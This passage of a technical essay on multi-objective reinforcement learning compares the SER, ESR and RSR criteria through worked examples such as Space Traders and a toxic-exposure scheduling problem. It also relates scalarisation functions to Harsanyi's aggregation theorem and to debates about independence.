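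The success rate of 0.9 applies only to runs that reach B. If the trader also flies direct from A, a tenth of all runs fail before reaching B, and the overall success rate is $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. For the direct flight from B to be acceptable, the trader must reach B in at least 0.88/0.9, or 97.8%, of runs. The agent can't determine whether this is so from its current state and accrued reward, because neither includes information about the runs that never reached B.

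Once the agent has settled on the direct flight from B, only the indirect flight from planet A meets the threshold. The resulting policy has a success rate of 90% and an average time of 19.9. The best policy has the same success rate and is 5.4 units faster. In experiments with 20,000 training runs per trial, the baseline learned the slower policy in 13 of 20 trials and the best policy in one. When the learning rate fell gradually to zero, which steadies the estimates, the baseline learned the slower policy in all 20.

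Ding and colleagues suggest that such failures went unreported partly because the usual test problems contain little randomness.

### Three attempted repairs

The first repair changes the rewards and keeps the algorithm. A failed flight now gives a reward of −1 in the first objective, so a success rate of 88% corresponds to a threshold of $0.88-0.12=0.76$. After a direct flight from A, the expected accrued reward is −0.1. Adding the expected future reward gives 0.7 for a direct flight from B and 0.9 for an indirect one, so the agent correctly chooses the indirect flight. These sums still differ from the true averages over all runs, 0.62 and 0.8, but each is on the same side of the threshold as its true average. With a falling learning rate, the agent found the best policy in all 20 trials.

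This success depends on where the agent receives the penalty. In a variant of the problem, an extra state separates the direct flight from its possible failure, so the accrued reward on planet B is zero again. The agent returned to the slower policy in all 20 trials.

The second repair, called MOSS, gives the agent statistics about other runs. It estimates the probability $p$ that a run reaches the current state, the average reward $\mathbf P$ accrued by then, and the average return $\mathbf E$ of the runs that never reach the state. It then scores each action by applying $u$ to

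$$p\,\big(\mathbf P+\mathbf Q(s,a)\big)+(1-p)\,\mathbf E .$$

For a trader who flew direct from A, the indirect flight from B gives

$$0.9\,\big[(0,-6)+(1,-10)\big]+0.1\,(0,-1)=(0.9,\,-14.5),$$

which is the true value of that policy. The same calculation gives the direct flight its true success rate of 0.81, so the agent rejects it. MOSS found the best policy in all 20 trials with a falling learning rate.

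MOSS failed in all 20 trials on another variant, which swaps the travel times of the two planets. The best policy in this variant flies indirect from A and direct from B, with an average time of 15.5, but MOSS always settled on the reverse order, which takes 18.7. It failed because of how it estimates $p$. A trader who always flies indirect from A is certain to reach B, but the agent also tries the other options during training, and MOSS counts those runs too. If the agent tries the direct flight and the teleporter in a tenth of runs each, $p$ is 0.975. The direct flight from B then appears to have a success rate of 0.8775, just short of the threshold.

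The third repair removes decisions on planet B. The agent treats each of the nine policies as a single option, picks one at the start and follows it for the whole run. It learns one vector per policy, so it can apply $u$ to each policy's average returns, as SER requires. This worked in 59 of 60 trials across the original problem and the two variants. But the number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With three actions, there are 59,049 policies for ten states and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

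The table shows how many of 20 trials ended with the best policy. The figures for MOSS with a constant learning rate come from the 2024 preprint.

| Method | Problem | Falling learning rate | Constant learning rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline | Original | 0 | 1 |
| Penalty for failure | Original | 20 | 10 |
| Penalty for failure | Extra state | 0 | 0 |
| MOSS | Original | 20 | 15 |
| MOSS | Swapped times | 0 | 0 |
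| Whole policies as options | Original | 20 | 14 |
| Whole policies as options | Extra state | 20 | 10 |
| Whole policies as options | Swapped times | 19 | 13 |

Another method, K-learning (Vincent, 2024), makes its estimates depend on the entire path so far. Ding and colleagues report that it finds the best policy on most attempts at such problems, but its tabular form needs memory that grows exponentially with the number of states.

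### Small errors near a threshold

The last column of the table isolates a second problem. An agent that chooses among whole policies cannot make the mistake on planet B, but with a constant learning rate it still ended up with a wrong policy in 23 of 60 trials.

With a constant learning rate, each new run keeps shifting the estimates, so they never settle. At the rate of 0.01 used in the experiments, an estimate of a 90% success rate fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.021, while the margin above the threshold is only 0.02. The best policy therefore appears to fail the requirement roughly a sixth of the time. A policy that succeeds in 85% of runs appears acceptable when its estimate is little more than one standard deviation too high, and two such policies are much faster than the best one. In one trial, even the estimate for flying direct both ways, which has a true success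 rate of 81%, twice rose above the threshold after a series of lucky runs.

Errors of this size would matter less with a weighted sum. If the agent overrates one action's score by 0.5 and picks it for that reason, it loses at most 0.5. With a threshold, the loss has no such limit. Suppose the score is the second objective if the first exceeds 8.8, and the second objective minus 100 otherwise. An action worth (10, 5) scores 5 and one worth (8.5, 6) scores −94. An error of 0.5 in the first objective makes the second action look like a 6, and choosing it costs 99. (Ding and colleagues, whose example this is, print the threshold as 0.88, but the example only works with 8.8.)

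Even an error that is the same for every action can do harm. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, using a version of Deep Sea Treasure with ten Pareto optimal outcomes, four of which a weighted sum can select. The agent did no learning. The experimenters added a positive error to the true values of the ten outcomes, and the agent then chose among them 1,000 times for each type of utility function, with random weights or thresholds.

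When the error was the same for all outcomes, weighted sums led to no wrong choices, since every score rose by the same amount. The threshold rule led to many wrong choices even when the error was small, and almost all were wrong when it was large. In one case the submarine had to return within 13 steps, and an outcome worth 18.5 that took 14 steps ranked eighth. Adding 2.5 to both objectives made the trip appear to take 11.5 steps, so the outcome ranked first. Chebyshev scores were less sensitive, and their wrong choices led to smaller losses. When the errors differed between outcomes, weighted sums also led to some wrong choices, though far less often than the threshold rule. Chebyshev scores led to more wrong choices than weighted sums, but for larger errors their average loss, relative to the worst possible choice, was slightly smaller.

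### When averaging hides a good action

The same paper describes a problem called value function interference, which can arise even if every estimate is an accurate average. Suppose there are three objectives and utility is twice the first minus the product of the other two. One action returns (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and both outcomes have a utility of 9. The other action always returns (8, −3, −3), which has a utility of 7. The agent stores the first action's average return, (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of only 5, so it prefers the second action.

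This preference is correct under SER and wrong under ESR. Vamplew and colleagues trained agents on this choice in 100 trials of 500 runs each for every combination of learning rate and exploration. With learning rates up to 0.7, the agent ended up choosing the second action in all but one trial. Only very high rates led to the first action, because the stored vector then stays close to the most recent outcome and hardly averages over earlier ones. Such rates are unlikely to work in larger random problems.

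The environment in the next example is deterministic. In state A, the agent chooses between going to B and going to C. In B it can take (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1), and in C it can take (8, −3, −3) or a much worse reward. Going to B is now better under both criteria, because either reward there has a utility of 9, against 7 for the best reward in C. But the two actions in B tie, and Q-learning usually breaks ties at random. The learned vector for going to B then moves towards (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of 5, so the agent goes to C.

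How far the vector drifts depends on the learning rate. If the vector is a fraction $x$ of the way from one reward to the other, its utility is $9-16x+16x^2$, which exceeds 7 only when $x$ is below about 0.15 or above 0.85. A low learning rate moves the vector only a little after each run, while a high one moves it almost all the way to the other reward. Medium rates tend to leave it near the middle, and the agents failed most often at these rates.

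This cannot happen with a weighted sum. If two vectors have the same weighted sum, so does every average of them, so the preceding state gets the right score however the agent breaks the tie.

Breaking ties in favour of the action with the lower number reduced the wrong results by 1,493, almost 30% of all trials. Preferring the higher number reduced them by 1,385, so the improvement did not come mainly from a bias towards the right action in A. Some settings still failed in most or all trials. Vamplew and colleagues think this happens because the preferred action changes while the estimates are still settling, and that this mixes the two rewards just as random choices do. To test the explanation, they lowered the first objective of one of the tied rewards by 0.0001, which leaves the comparison between B and C almost unchanged. Nearly all trials then ended with the right policy, even with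 random tie-breaking. Larger learning systems may be more vulnerable, since earlier research found that agents with neural networks change their preferred actions very often during training.

### Wrong criterion or wrong algorithm

These failures need different remedies. In the first interference example, the agent correctly maximizes SER, but the user wants ESR, so better estimates of the average would not help. The agent could learn the distribution of returns for each action and average the utilities, which gives 9 for the first action. It could also receive each increase in utility as an ordinary reward, as in the augmented problem described earlier. This removes the interference, but the agent no longer learns the separate vectors that would let it serve users with other utility functions.

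In Space Traders, the user's requirement is about averages, since no single run has a success rate of 88%. Applying a threshold rule to each run would change the task. If a failed run loses 100 points and every run loses one point per unit of travel time, the ESR score of a policy is minus its average time, minus 100 times its failure rate. This is a weighted sum, which ordinary Q-learning can maximize, and the best policy is to fly indirect both ways. With a smaller penalty for failure, the best policy can be to teleport from A and fly indirect from B, or to teleport both ways. But no penalty makes flying direct from A and indirect from B the best policy. It beats teleporting from A and flying indirect from B only if the penalty is above 120, and it beats flying indirect both ways only if the penalty is below 75.

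For a user who does want SER, algorithms go wrong in Space Traders when they decide state by state. Ding and colleagues recommend policy-gradient methods, which improve the policy as a whole. These methods need a score whose gradient points towards better policies. If every policy below the threshold gets a fixed penalty of 100, a small change in the success rate doesn't affect the score except at the threshold. The gradient therefore always favours faster travel, even when this takes the success rate below 88%, and following it leads to teleporting both ways. If policies below the threshold instead score higher the more often they succeed, following the gradient raises their success rate back towards the threshold.

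Optimization over occupancy measures avoids the difficulty by treating the threshold as a constraint. If the trader may randomize, minimizing the average time subject to a success rate of at least 88% is a linear program. The best policy teleports from planet A with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the indirect route, and it always takes the indirect route from planet B. Its success rate is $0.8\times0.85+0.2=0.88$ and its average time is 11.2, which is 3.3 less than the best deterministic policy's.

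A user who insists on a deterministic policy cannot just take this policy's most probable action on each planet. Röpke and colleagues found that policy-gradient methods with nonlinear scores usually moved towards deterministic policies during training, and that one can enforce determinism when the agent acts. But here the most probable actions are teleporting from A and flying indirect from B, which together succeed in only 85% of runs.

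## Toxic exposure at work: which criterion fits which decision

The trader in Space Traders wanted a success rate, which only makes sense as an average over many flights, but other users never experience an average. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* therefore recommends SER when the user's utility comes from the average over many runs, and ESR when it comes from a single run. By this rule, SER would suit the daily commuter mentioned earlier, and ESR would suit the patient.

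The number of runs can be misleading, so a better test is whether a good run can compensate for a bad one. In the guide's example, a commuter with a flexible employer can make up for a late arrival by being early on other days. If a strict employer fines every late arrival, being early on other days doesn't help, so the same daily journey calls for ESR.

### One policy for many patients

A hospital uses one treatment policy for thousands of patients, each of whom goes through it once. In the earlier example, one treatment returns (1, 0) or (0, 1) at random and the other always returns (0.45, 0.45), where the objectives are effectiveness and comfort and utility is their product. Over many patients, the first treatment averages (0.5, 0.5), so it has the higher utility under SER, 0.25 against about 0.20. But every patient who receives it has a utility of zero, no matter how many are treated.

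A hospital that wants the highest average patient benefit should therefore use ESR too, even though it runs the policy thousands of times. SER suits quantities that the hospital pools across patients, such as spending or bed days, because a patient who uses less offsets one who uses more. If the hospital cares about both patient benefit and pooled quantities, neither criterion is enough by itself.

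### Between one run and infinitely many

Some users live with the average of only a few runs. Suppose an agent faces the earlier three-action choice $K$ times, independently, and the utility is the product of the two average returns. The expected utility is then

$$\frac1K\,\text{ESR}+\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)\text{SER}.$$

For the fair coin between (9, 1) and (1, 9), this gives $25-16/K$. A single run scores 9, two score 17 and ten score 23.4. Always taking (4, 4) scores 16 whatever $K$ is, so the coin is already better with two runs. (An agent that can coordinate its runs does better still, since taking each extreme once gives exactly (5, 5).)

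In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) study this kind of objective for utilities that depend on how often the agent visits each state. Planning for infinitely many runs when there will be only $n$ can lead to the wrong policy. If the utility changes at a limited rate, their bound on the resulting loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. They give a trading strategy, autonomous driving and medical treatment as examples where only a single run may matter.

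Making a run longer does not necessarily bring its visit frequencies closer to the average over runs. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) show this in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* with an agent that chooses once between two states and then stays in the one it chose forever. For strongly convex cost functions, they prove that the gap between the $K$-run score and the infinite-run score is at least proportional to the variance of the visit frequencies divided by $K$.

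### Three employees and three tasks

In other problems, harm occurs on several timescales at once. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that assigns three employees to three toxic tasks every day for 30 days. A high dose can harm an employee within a day, while lower doses can cause harm through the monthly total or the average over many months.

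The tasks have toxicities of 70, 25 and 10, and the employees have skill levels of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2. An employee with skill $S$ on a task with toxicity $T$ receives a daily dose of $(1-S)T$, plus random noise, with negative doses set to zero. Without the noise, the doses are:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Employee 1 | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Employee 2 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Employee 3 | 56 | 20 | 8 |

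Each employee counts as one objective. For a daily dose $d$ and a monthly total $D$, an employee's scores are

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{0.5(d-25)}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{0.02(D-400)}} .$$

Both scores fall from almost 1 to almost 0 as exposure rises. The daily score equals one half at a dose of 25, and the monthly score equals one half at a total of 400. The company adds up the employees' scores, so the maximum is 3. SER applies the monthly formula to average totals, while ESR applies it to each month's totals and then averages the results.

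The daily score requires a third criterion, which Mertens and colleagues call returns of scalarised rewards (RSR). It applies $u$ to each step's reward vector and then adds up the results:

$$\text{RSR:}\quad \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\,u(\mathbf r_k)\Big].$$

Scoring each step separately gives an ordinary problem with one reward, so the Bellman equation holds. This is correct when the harm occurs at each step, but it was a mistake in the one-state problem, where the user cared about the total. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car that hits obstacles. The risk of injury rises nonlinearly with the force of a collision, and many gentle bumps do not add up to one violent crash.

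### What the criteria recommend

Three schedules show how the scores conflict. The first keeps employees 1, 2 and 3 on tasks 1, 2 and 3, which matches skill to toxicity. The second always gives task 1 to employee 3, task 2 to employee 1 and task 3 to employee 2. The third rotates the employees to make their monthly totals almost equal. It uses the matched assignment for 16 days, swaps tasks 2 and 3 for six days, and for the other eight days puts employee 2 on task 1, employee 3 on task 2 and employee 1 on task 3. Without noise, they score:

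| Schedule | Monthly totals | Average daily score | Monthly score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Matched to skill | 525, 300, 240 | 2.98 | 1.92 |
| Employee 3 on task 1 | 188, 120, 1,680 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| Rotation | 405, 408, 408 | 2.73 | 1.40 |

No schedule can keep all three employees at or below 400, because they would have to work at average toxicities of at most 53.3, 33.3 and 16.7. Those limits add up to 103.3, but the toxicities of the tasks add up to 105.

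Mertens and colleagues trained a different algorithm for each criterion, with three random seeds each, and compared the totals over 50 simulated months. The RSR agent kept employees on the tasks that suited their skills. The ESR agent rotated them and kept all three totals close to 400, though some daily doses were too high. The SER agent kept employees 1 and 2 under the limit by rotating them, at employee 3's expense, and its totals varied more between months.

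The RSR result agrees with the table, but the difference between ESR and SER probably comes from the learning algorithms. The schedule that sacrifices employee 3 scores 1.98 in a single month, compared with 1.40 for the rotation, so it is also better under ESR. Without noise, the two criteria should hardly differ here, because the agent can achieve almost any average division of the doses within a single month. Noise lowers the scores in the table but doesn't change their order.

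A fourth agent maximized the product of the average daily score, the ESR score and the SER score. Its policy, found by an evolutionary algorithm that tries many variations and keeps what works, gave task 1 to employee 3 even more often than the SER agent did. Mertens and colleagues call such a schedule optimal for the combined objective, but without noise the matched schedule has a higher product (about 10.9) than always giving task 1 to employee 3 (about 7.9). The example still shows that a schedule can be safe every day and harmful over a month, since the matched schedule exposes employee 1 to a total of 525. It is weaker evidence that combining the timescales requires a sacrifice.

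The harm function also flattens at high exposure. Once an employee's total is well above 400, their monthly score is close to zero and further exposure hardly lowers it. The sum of the scores is therefore slightly higher when employee 3 gets a total of 1,680 than when employee 1 gets a total of 525. A company that objects to this needs to combine the employees' scores differently, which switching from SER to ESR does not do.

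### Scoring the runs and then the averages

Kim and colleagues propose a more general objective with two functions:

$$G\big(\mathbb E[F(\mathbf R)]\big).$$

The function $F$ turns the return vector of each run into one or more scores. The agent averages each score over runs, and $G$ combines the averages into a single number. The familiar criteria are special cases:

| Criterion | $F$, applied to each run | $G$, applied to the averages |
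|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | leaves the returns unchanged | weighted sum |
| SER | leaves the returns unchanged | $u$ |
| ESR | $u$ | leaves the average unchanged |

For the hospital, $F$ could give each patient's utility and treatment cost, while $G$ rewards average utility and penalizes average spending above the budget.

In the toxicity problem, let $F$ give the three employees' monthly scores and let $G$ multiply their averages. The rotation now scores 0.10, the matched schedule 0.06, and the schedule that sacrifices employee 3 almost zero. The company can do better by varying who takes the risk. Suppose that each month it chooses with equal probability among the matched schedule, the one that sacrifices employee 3, and one that sacrifices employee 2 by giving employee 1 task 2 and employee 3 task 3. The employees' average scores are then 0.68, 0.63 and 0.64, and their product is 0.27.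 Taking turns is better than sharing the exposure equally every month because a safe month is worth much more than a slightly overexposed one.

Kim and colleagues optimize such objectives by returning to the augmented problem and rewarding the agent for each increase in $F$. If $G$ is concave, this is again a convex program over occupancy measures. Their algorithm, AETDICE, approximates this program using only a fixed set of recorded runs. It estimates how much more or less often the best policy would take each recorded action than it occurs in the data, then learns to imitate the recorded actions, weighted by those estimates.

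### Experiments with both kinds of score

The first experiments move the nonlinearity gradually from the runs to the averages. For $0<\alpha<1$ and positive returns, the balanced scalarized return (BSR) uses

$$F_i(\mathbf R)=\frac{R_i^{\alpha}-1}{\alpha},\qquad G(\mathbf v)=\sum_i\frac{v_i^{1-\alpha}-1}{1-\alpha}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes ESR with the sum of logarithms, and as it approaches 1, it becomes SER with the same function. In the taxi simulation, Kim and colleagues trained agents for both extremes and for $\alpha=0.5$, then tested each agent on all three objectives. The scores are averages over three seeds on a logarithmic scale:

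| Trained for | ESR score | BSR score | SER score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ESR | 1.197 | −0.797 | 1.130 |
| BSR | 0.193 | −0.788 | 1.748 |
| SER | 0.110 | −1.045 | 1.804 |

Each agent did best on the objective it was trained for, but the BSR agent's lead on its own objective was only 0.009. It came close to the SER agent on SER but had almost none of the ESR agent's advantage on ESR.

In a maze with three goals, one for each objective, balancing the objectives within each run lowered the total reward. At every step, the agent earned more in an objective the closer it was to that objective's goal. The SER agent tended to specialize in one goal per run and collected a total of about 214 over the three objectives. The ESR agent divided its time among the goals and collected 86, because it spent much of the run travelling.

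Another experiment used a simulated four-legged robot whose two objectives were movement in perpendicular directions. With equal weights, a weighted sum made it walk diagonally. Kim and colleagues also tried exponential functions for $F$, which reward a high return in one direction more than moderate returns in both. When $G$ was linear, the robot walked in the same direction in every run. When $G$ was the sum of logarithms, it walked in one direction in 67% of runs and in the other in 33%, as employees might take turns with a dangerous task.

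On this last objective, with data from well-trained policies, AETDICE scored 13.69 and the best competing method scored 13.05. This difference means the product of the two average utilities almost doubled. With data from weaker policies, AETDICE led by only about 0.1. Results for a two-legged robot were also mixed. AETDICE had a clear lead on the weaker data, but the scores on the better data were close, at 13.87 and 13.78, and AETDICE's standard deviation there was 0.78. There is less reason to use AETDICE when $G$ is linear. On the four-legged robot, an ordinary offline algorithm with the augmented state scored 1,251 on the ESR objective, compared with 1,067 for AETDICE.

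Kim and colleagues also trained the two-legged robot to move efficiently, using a ratio of speed to energy use. When the ratio was weighted mostly toward saving energy, the robot often collapsed. Adding a second score for keeping the upper body in a safe position prevented this and raised the efficiency score from 0.107 to 0.330. The paper is unclear about which criterion the safety score follows. The text applies a logarithm to each run's safety total, but the printed formula applies it to the average, which could let good runs compensate for a fall.

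### Daily doses and long-run averages

As defined, $F$ depends only on each run's totals. A month with a dose of 2 every day and a month with a single dose of 60 have the same total, so $F$ gives them the same value, although 60 in one day is far above the daily threshold. A designer can fix this by making each employee's daily score an additional objective. The monthly total of these scores is an ordinary return, so $F$ can use it. This doubles both the number of objectives and the number of accrued totals in the augmented state, from three to six. AETDICE would then need recorded runs that cover many more combinations of totals.

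Long-run exposure is harder to include. If the company chooses at random among the three turn-taking schedules, employee 3 has a safe month two-thirds of the time, but their monthly total averages 720. To count this harm, $F$ can leave the monthly totals unchanged, and $G$ can apply the S-shaped harm function to their averages. But that function isn't concave, so AETDICE's convex program no longer applies.

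Toxicologists also distinguish exposure over periods of up to 90 days, or about three monthly runs. Mertens and colleagues suggest scoring the sum of the doses over three runs. The company could also treat 90 days as a single run. The schedule could then depend on what happened in the previous two months, but the planning problem would be longer.

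## Two subagents and a coin: what a composite agent can coherently want

The company in the last example had to combine the interests of three employees into one schedule. Any agent with several objectives is in a similar position if we treat each objective as a subagent that wants to maximize its own expected return. The scalarization function then determines how far the composite agent follows each subagent, and we can ask whether the resulting preferences are coherent.

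Suppose the composite can have a sure (4, 4) or a fair coin that pays (9, 1) or (1, 9), as in the three-action problem. Each subagent expects 5 from the coin and would otherwise get 4, so both want the coin. Three possible composites score the options as follows:

| Composite | Sure (4, 4) | (9, 1) | (1, 9) | Coin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ESR with the product | 16 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| SER with the product | 16 | 9 | 9 | 25 |
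| Weighted sum, weights of one half | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The ESR composite refuses the coin even though both subagents prefer it to (4, 4). The SER composite accepts the coin, but strictly prefers it to both of its possible outcomes. The weighted sum avoids both faults. Whatever the weights, the coin scores 5 and (4, 4) scores 4, so the weighted sum favors the coin, as the subagents do. One of the coin's two outcomes always scores at least 5, so the weighted sum never strictly prefers the coin to both.

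What is wrong with preferring a coin to both of its outcomes? It violates the independence axiom, one of the conditions from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility theory in the 1940s. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, use a version of it. For all lotteries $p$, $q$ and $r$ and every probability $\alpha$ above zero,

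$$p\succsim q\quad\text{if and only if}\quad \alpha p+(1-\alpha)r\ \succsim\ \alpha q+(1-\alpha)r,$$

where $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, must not change which is better. The usual argument for this is that the two mixtures differ only in the cases where the agent gets $p$ or $q$, so only the comparison of $p$ and $q$ should matter.

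The SER composite ranks (4, 4) above (9, 1), by 16 to 9. Mixing each of them equally with (1, 9) reverses the order. The first mixture averages (2.5, 6.5) and scores 16.25, while the second is our coin and scores 25.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi proved, for societies, that the weighted sum is the only way to avoid both faults. Harsanyi recounts that Abram Bergson had recommended letting economists define social welfare by any function that suited their ethical views, much as designers now choose a scalarization function. Harsanyi showed that a few plausible conditions greatly restrict that choice.

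The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states three premises about a fixed group of individuals and a set of lotteries:

- The overall ranking of the lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- Each individual's ranking satisfies them too.
- If every individual finds one lottery at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall, and if someone also finds it strictly better, it is strictly better overall.

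The last premise is a Pareto condition that applies to lotteries before anyone knows how they turn out. Together, the premises imply that the overall ranking maximizes the expected sum of the individuals' utilities, if we choose a suitable scale for each utility function. If the scales are fixed in advance, the sum generally needs weights. Mongin (1994) weakens the Pareto condition, requiring only that the overall ranking be indifferent between two lotteries when every individual is. The overall utility is then still a weighted sum plus a constant, but some weights could be zero or negative.

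The proof is short. Let $V_i(p)$ be the expected utility of lottery $p$ for individual $i$, and let $W(p)$ be its expected utility for the composite. If two lotteries give every individual the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent, so the composite must be indifferent as well. Its utility therefore depends only on the vector of individual expected utilities, and we can write $W(p)=\varphi(\mathbf V(p))$ for some function $\varphi$. Now mix two lotteries with vectors $\mathbf x$ and $\mathbf y$ in proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. All the expected utilities average in these proportions, including the composite's, so

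$$\varphi\big(\lambda\mathbf x+(1-\lambda)\mathbf y\big)=\lambda\,\varphi(\mathbf x)+(1-\lambda)\,\varphi(\mathbf y).$$

A function that satisfies this equation has no curvature, so $\varphi(\mathbf v)=\sum_i a_iv_i+b$. If one individual can gain while the others stay the same, the strict part of the Pareto condition makes that individual's weight $a_i$ positive.

The ESR composite maximizes an expected utility, namely the expected product, so it must violate the Pareto condition. In fact, for every lottery over the three outcomes (4, 4), (9, 1) and (1, 9), its score equals

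$$44-3.5\,(V_1+V_2).$$

If these are the only outcomes, the composite behaves exactly as if it wanted both subagents to get less. It would rank a sure (5, 5) above everything else, so it is not really spiteful. But it scores a sure (5, 5) at 25 and the coin at 9, even though both subagents are indifferent between the two.

The theorem does not determine the weights, which matter a great deal here. At weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the composite always takes (9, 1) if it can, so subagent 2 gets 1 even when (4, 4) is available. A composite that maximises a weighted sum cannot compromise between the two extremes. It can toss a coin between them only when it is indifferent, and then it has no reason to prefer tossing to favouring one subagent.

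### Which SER composites satisfy independence

An SER composite with an increasing utility function $u$ never overrides a unanimous preference, because a lottery that gives both subagents more on average also scores higher. By Harsanyi's theorem, such a composite must violate independence unless it ranks lotteries as a weighted sum would. We can also show this directly, without assuming that $u$ is increasing.

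Suppose the composite is indifferent between two value vectors $\mathbf x$ and $\mathbf y$, and that it satisfies independence. Mixing each of them with $\mathbf y$ shows that it is also indifferent between $\mathbf y$ and every point on the segment from $\mathbf x$ to $\mathbf y$. Its indifference curves are therefore straight. Mixing each of them with some third vector $\mathbf z$ moves both ends of the segment the same fraction of the way toward $\mathbf z$. The new segment is parallel to the old one, and the composite is indifferent along it too, so all the indifference lines are parallel. Independence also makes the score change in the same direction throughout as we cross these lines. For a continuous $u$, this leaves only

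$$u(\mathbf v)=h(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf v)$$

with $h$ strictly increasing. This is the same form that guaranteed a policy optimal from every state in the chain problem, and again $h$ does not affect the ranking.

The product fails the test because (9, 1) and (1, 9) score the same, while the point halfway between them scores higher. The smaller of the two expected returns fails for the same reason. Any SER composite that prefers balance for its own sake has indifference curves that bend toward the origin, and this bend makes it strictly prefer the coin.

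### In favour of the coin

Peter Diamond thought that a society should sometimes have this preference. In a 1967 comment on Harsanyi's paper, he imagined a society of two people that can either give the first person a utility of 1 and the second 0, or toss a fair coin to decide who gets the 1. If the society doesn't mind who gets it, independence requires it to be indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing the first person. Diamond found tossing strictly better, because it gives the second person a fair chance. He accepted independence for individual choices and rejected it only for social ones.

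The SER composite prefers the coin, as Diamond does. It scores the coin at $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ and either guaranteed outcome at 0. An ESR composite with the same function scores all three options at 0, because the loser's chance of winning does not affect its score.

However, Diamond's case only compares a coin with an arbitrary choice between its own outcomes. Our problem also includes a sure (4, 4), which makes the SER composite look worse. It ranks (4, 4) above both (9, 1) and (1, 9), so it knows before the toss that it will rank the result below what it gave up, whichever way the coin lands. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve have argued, in work that Greaves cites, that one should decide as one would with full information. Here we know what that decision would be without having the information, because the composite would take (4, 4) in either case. The subagents agree on the coin only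 while neither knows who will lose, so on this view the ESR composite is right to override them.

Unanimity can also rest on a mistake. Suppose subagent 1 is 90% sure that the coin will land on (9, 1) and subagent 2 is 90% sure that it will land on (1, 9). Each expects 8.2 from the toss, although the two returns always add up to 10. Greaves mentions an objection of this kind by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who hold that people's tastes deserve deference but their factual beliefs do not. The objection does not apply when both subagents know that the coin is fair, and I would not call their agreement an error in that case. The dispute is then over whether a fair chance is worth something to a subagent that ends up with 1.

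The forum essay *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* takes the opposite side from Diamond. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer.) The essay recommends giving up any extra term for equality that conflicts with Harsanyi's axioms, because intuitions about distributing goods may not apply to distributing utility. A second loaf of bread is worth less to its owner than the first, but a utility function should already account for this. It therefore matters whether the numbers in our example are more like loaves or more like utilities, which we discuss later.

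### After the coin has landed

A more practical objection is that the SER composite may keep tossing the coin. Suppose the coin lands on (9, 1) and someone offers another toss. If the composite considers only what it can still get, another toss is worth 25 and keeping the result is worth 9, so it tosses again. The same reasoning applies after every toss. If each extra toss lowers both objectives by 0.1, then after ten of them the composite holds (8, 0) or (0, 8). The winner and the loser of the last toss each get 1 less than the winner and the loser of the first.

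The composite can also end up worse off in both objectives because its preference reverses after the toss. If it starts with (4, 4), it will exchange that for the coin. After the toss, it will give up 0.1 in each objective to get (4, 4) back, since the remaining (3.9, 3.9) scores 15.21 and the result of the toss scores 9.

Mark Machina answered objections of this kind in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989). His example is a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. After the toss, the losing child asks for another toss and reminds her that she prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to the winner. She refuses, because that child has already had a chance. Machina argues that an agent whose preferences violate independence has no reason to treat the rest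 of a decision as if it were a new one, because the risks it has already taken may still matter to it.

The arithmetic supports him. Evaluated from the start, a plan to toss again only after (9, 1) has the average

$$\tfrac12(5,5)+\tfrac12(1,9)=(3,7),$$

which scores 21 instead of 25. Tossing again after either result brings the average back to (5, 5), minus the cost. Paying to return to (4, 4) gives a sure (3.9, 3.9). None of these plans beats a single toss, so a composite that sticks to the plan it made at the start cannot be exploited by either offer.

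Scott Garrabrant's series of essays *Geometric Rationality* (2022) makes a fuller case against independence. In this argument, he calls an agent geometrically rational if it maximizes the geometric mean of its subagents' expected utilities. With two equally weighted subagents, this mean is the square root of the product of their expected utilities, so the agent is an SER composite with Nash welfare as its scalarization function.

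In Garrabrant's example, a married couple is deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is stronger. There is also an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which would be much better for Bob and about as good as Boston for Alice. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but his description fits if Alice values Atlanta at 3 and Boston and California at 2, while Bob values Atlanta at 1, Boston at 2 and California at 10.

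| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Boston | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |

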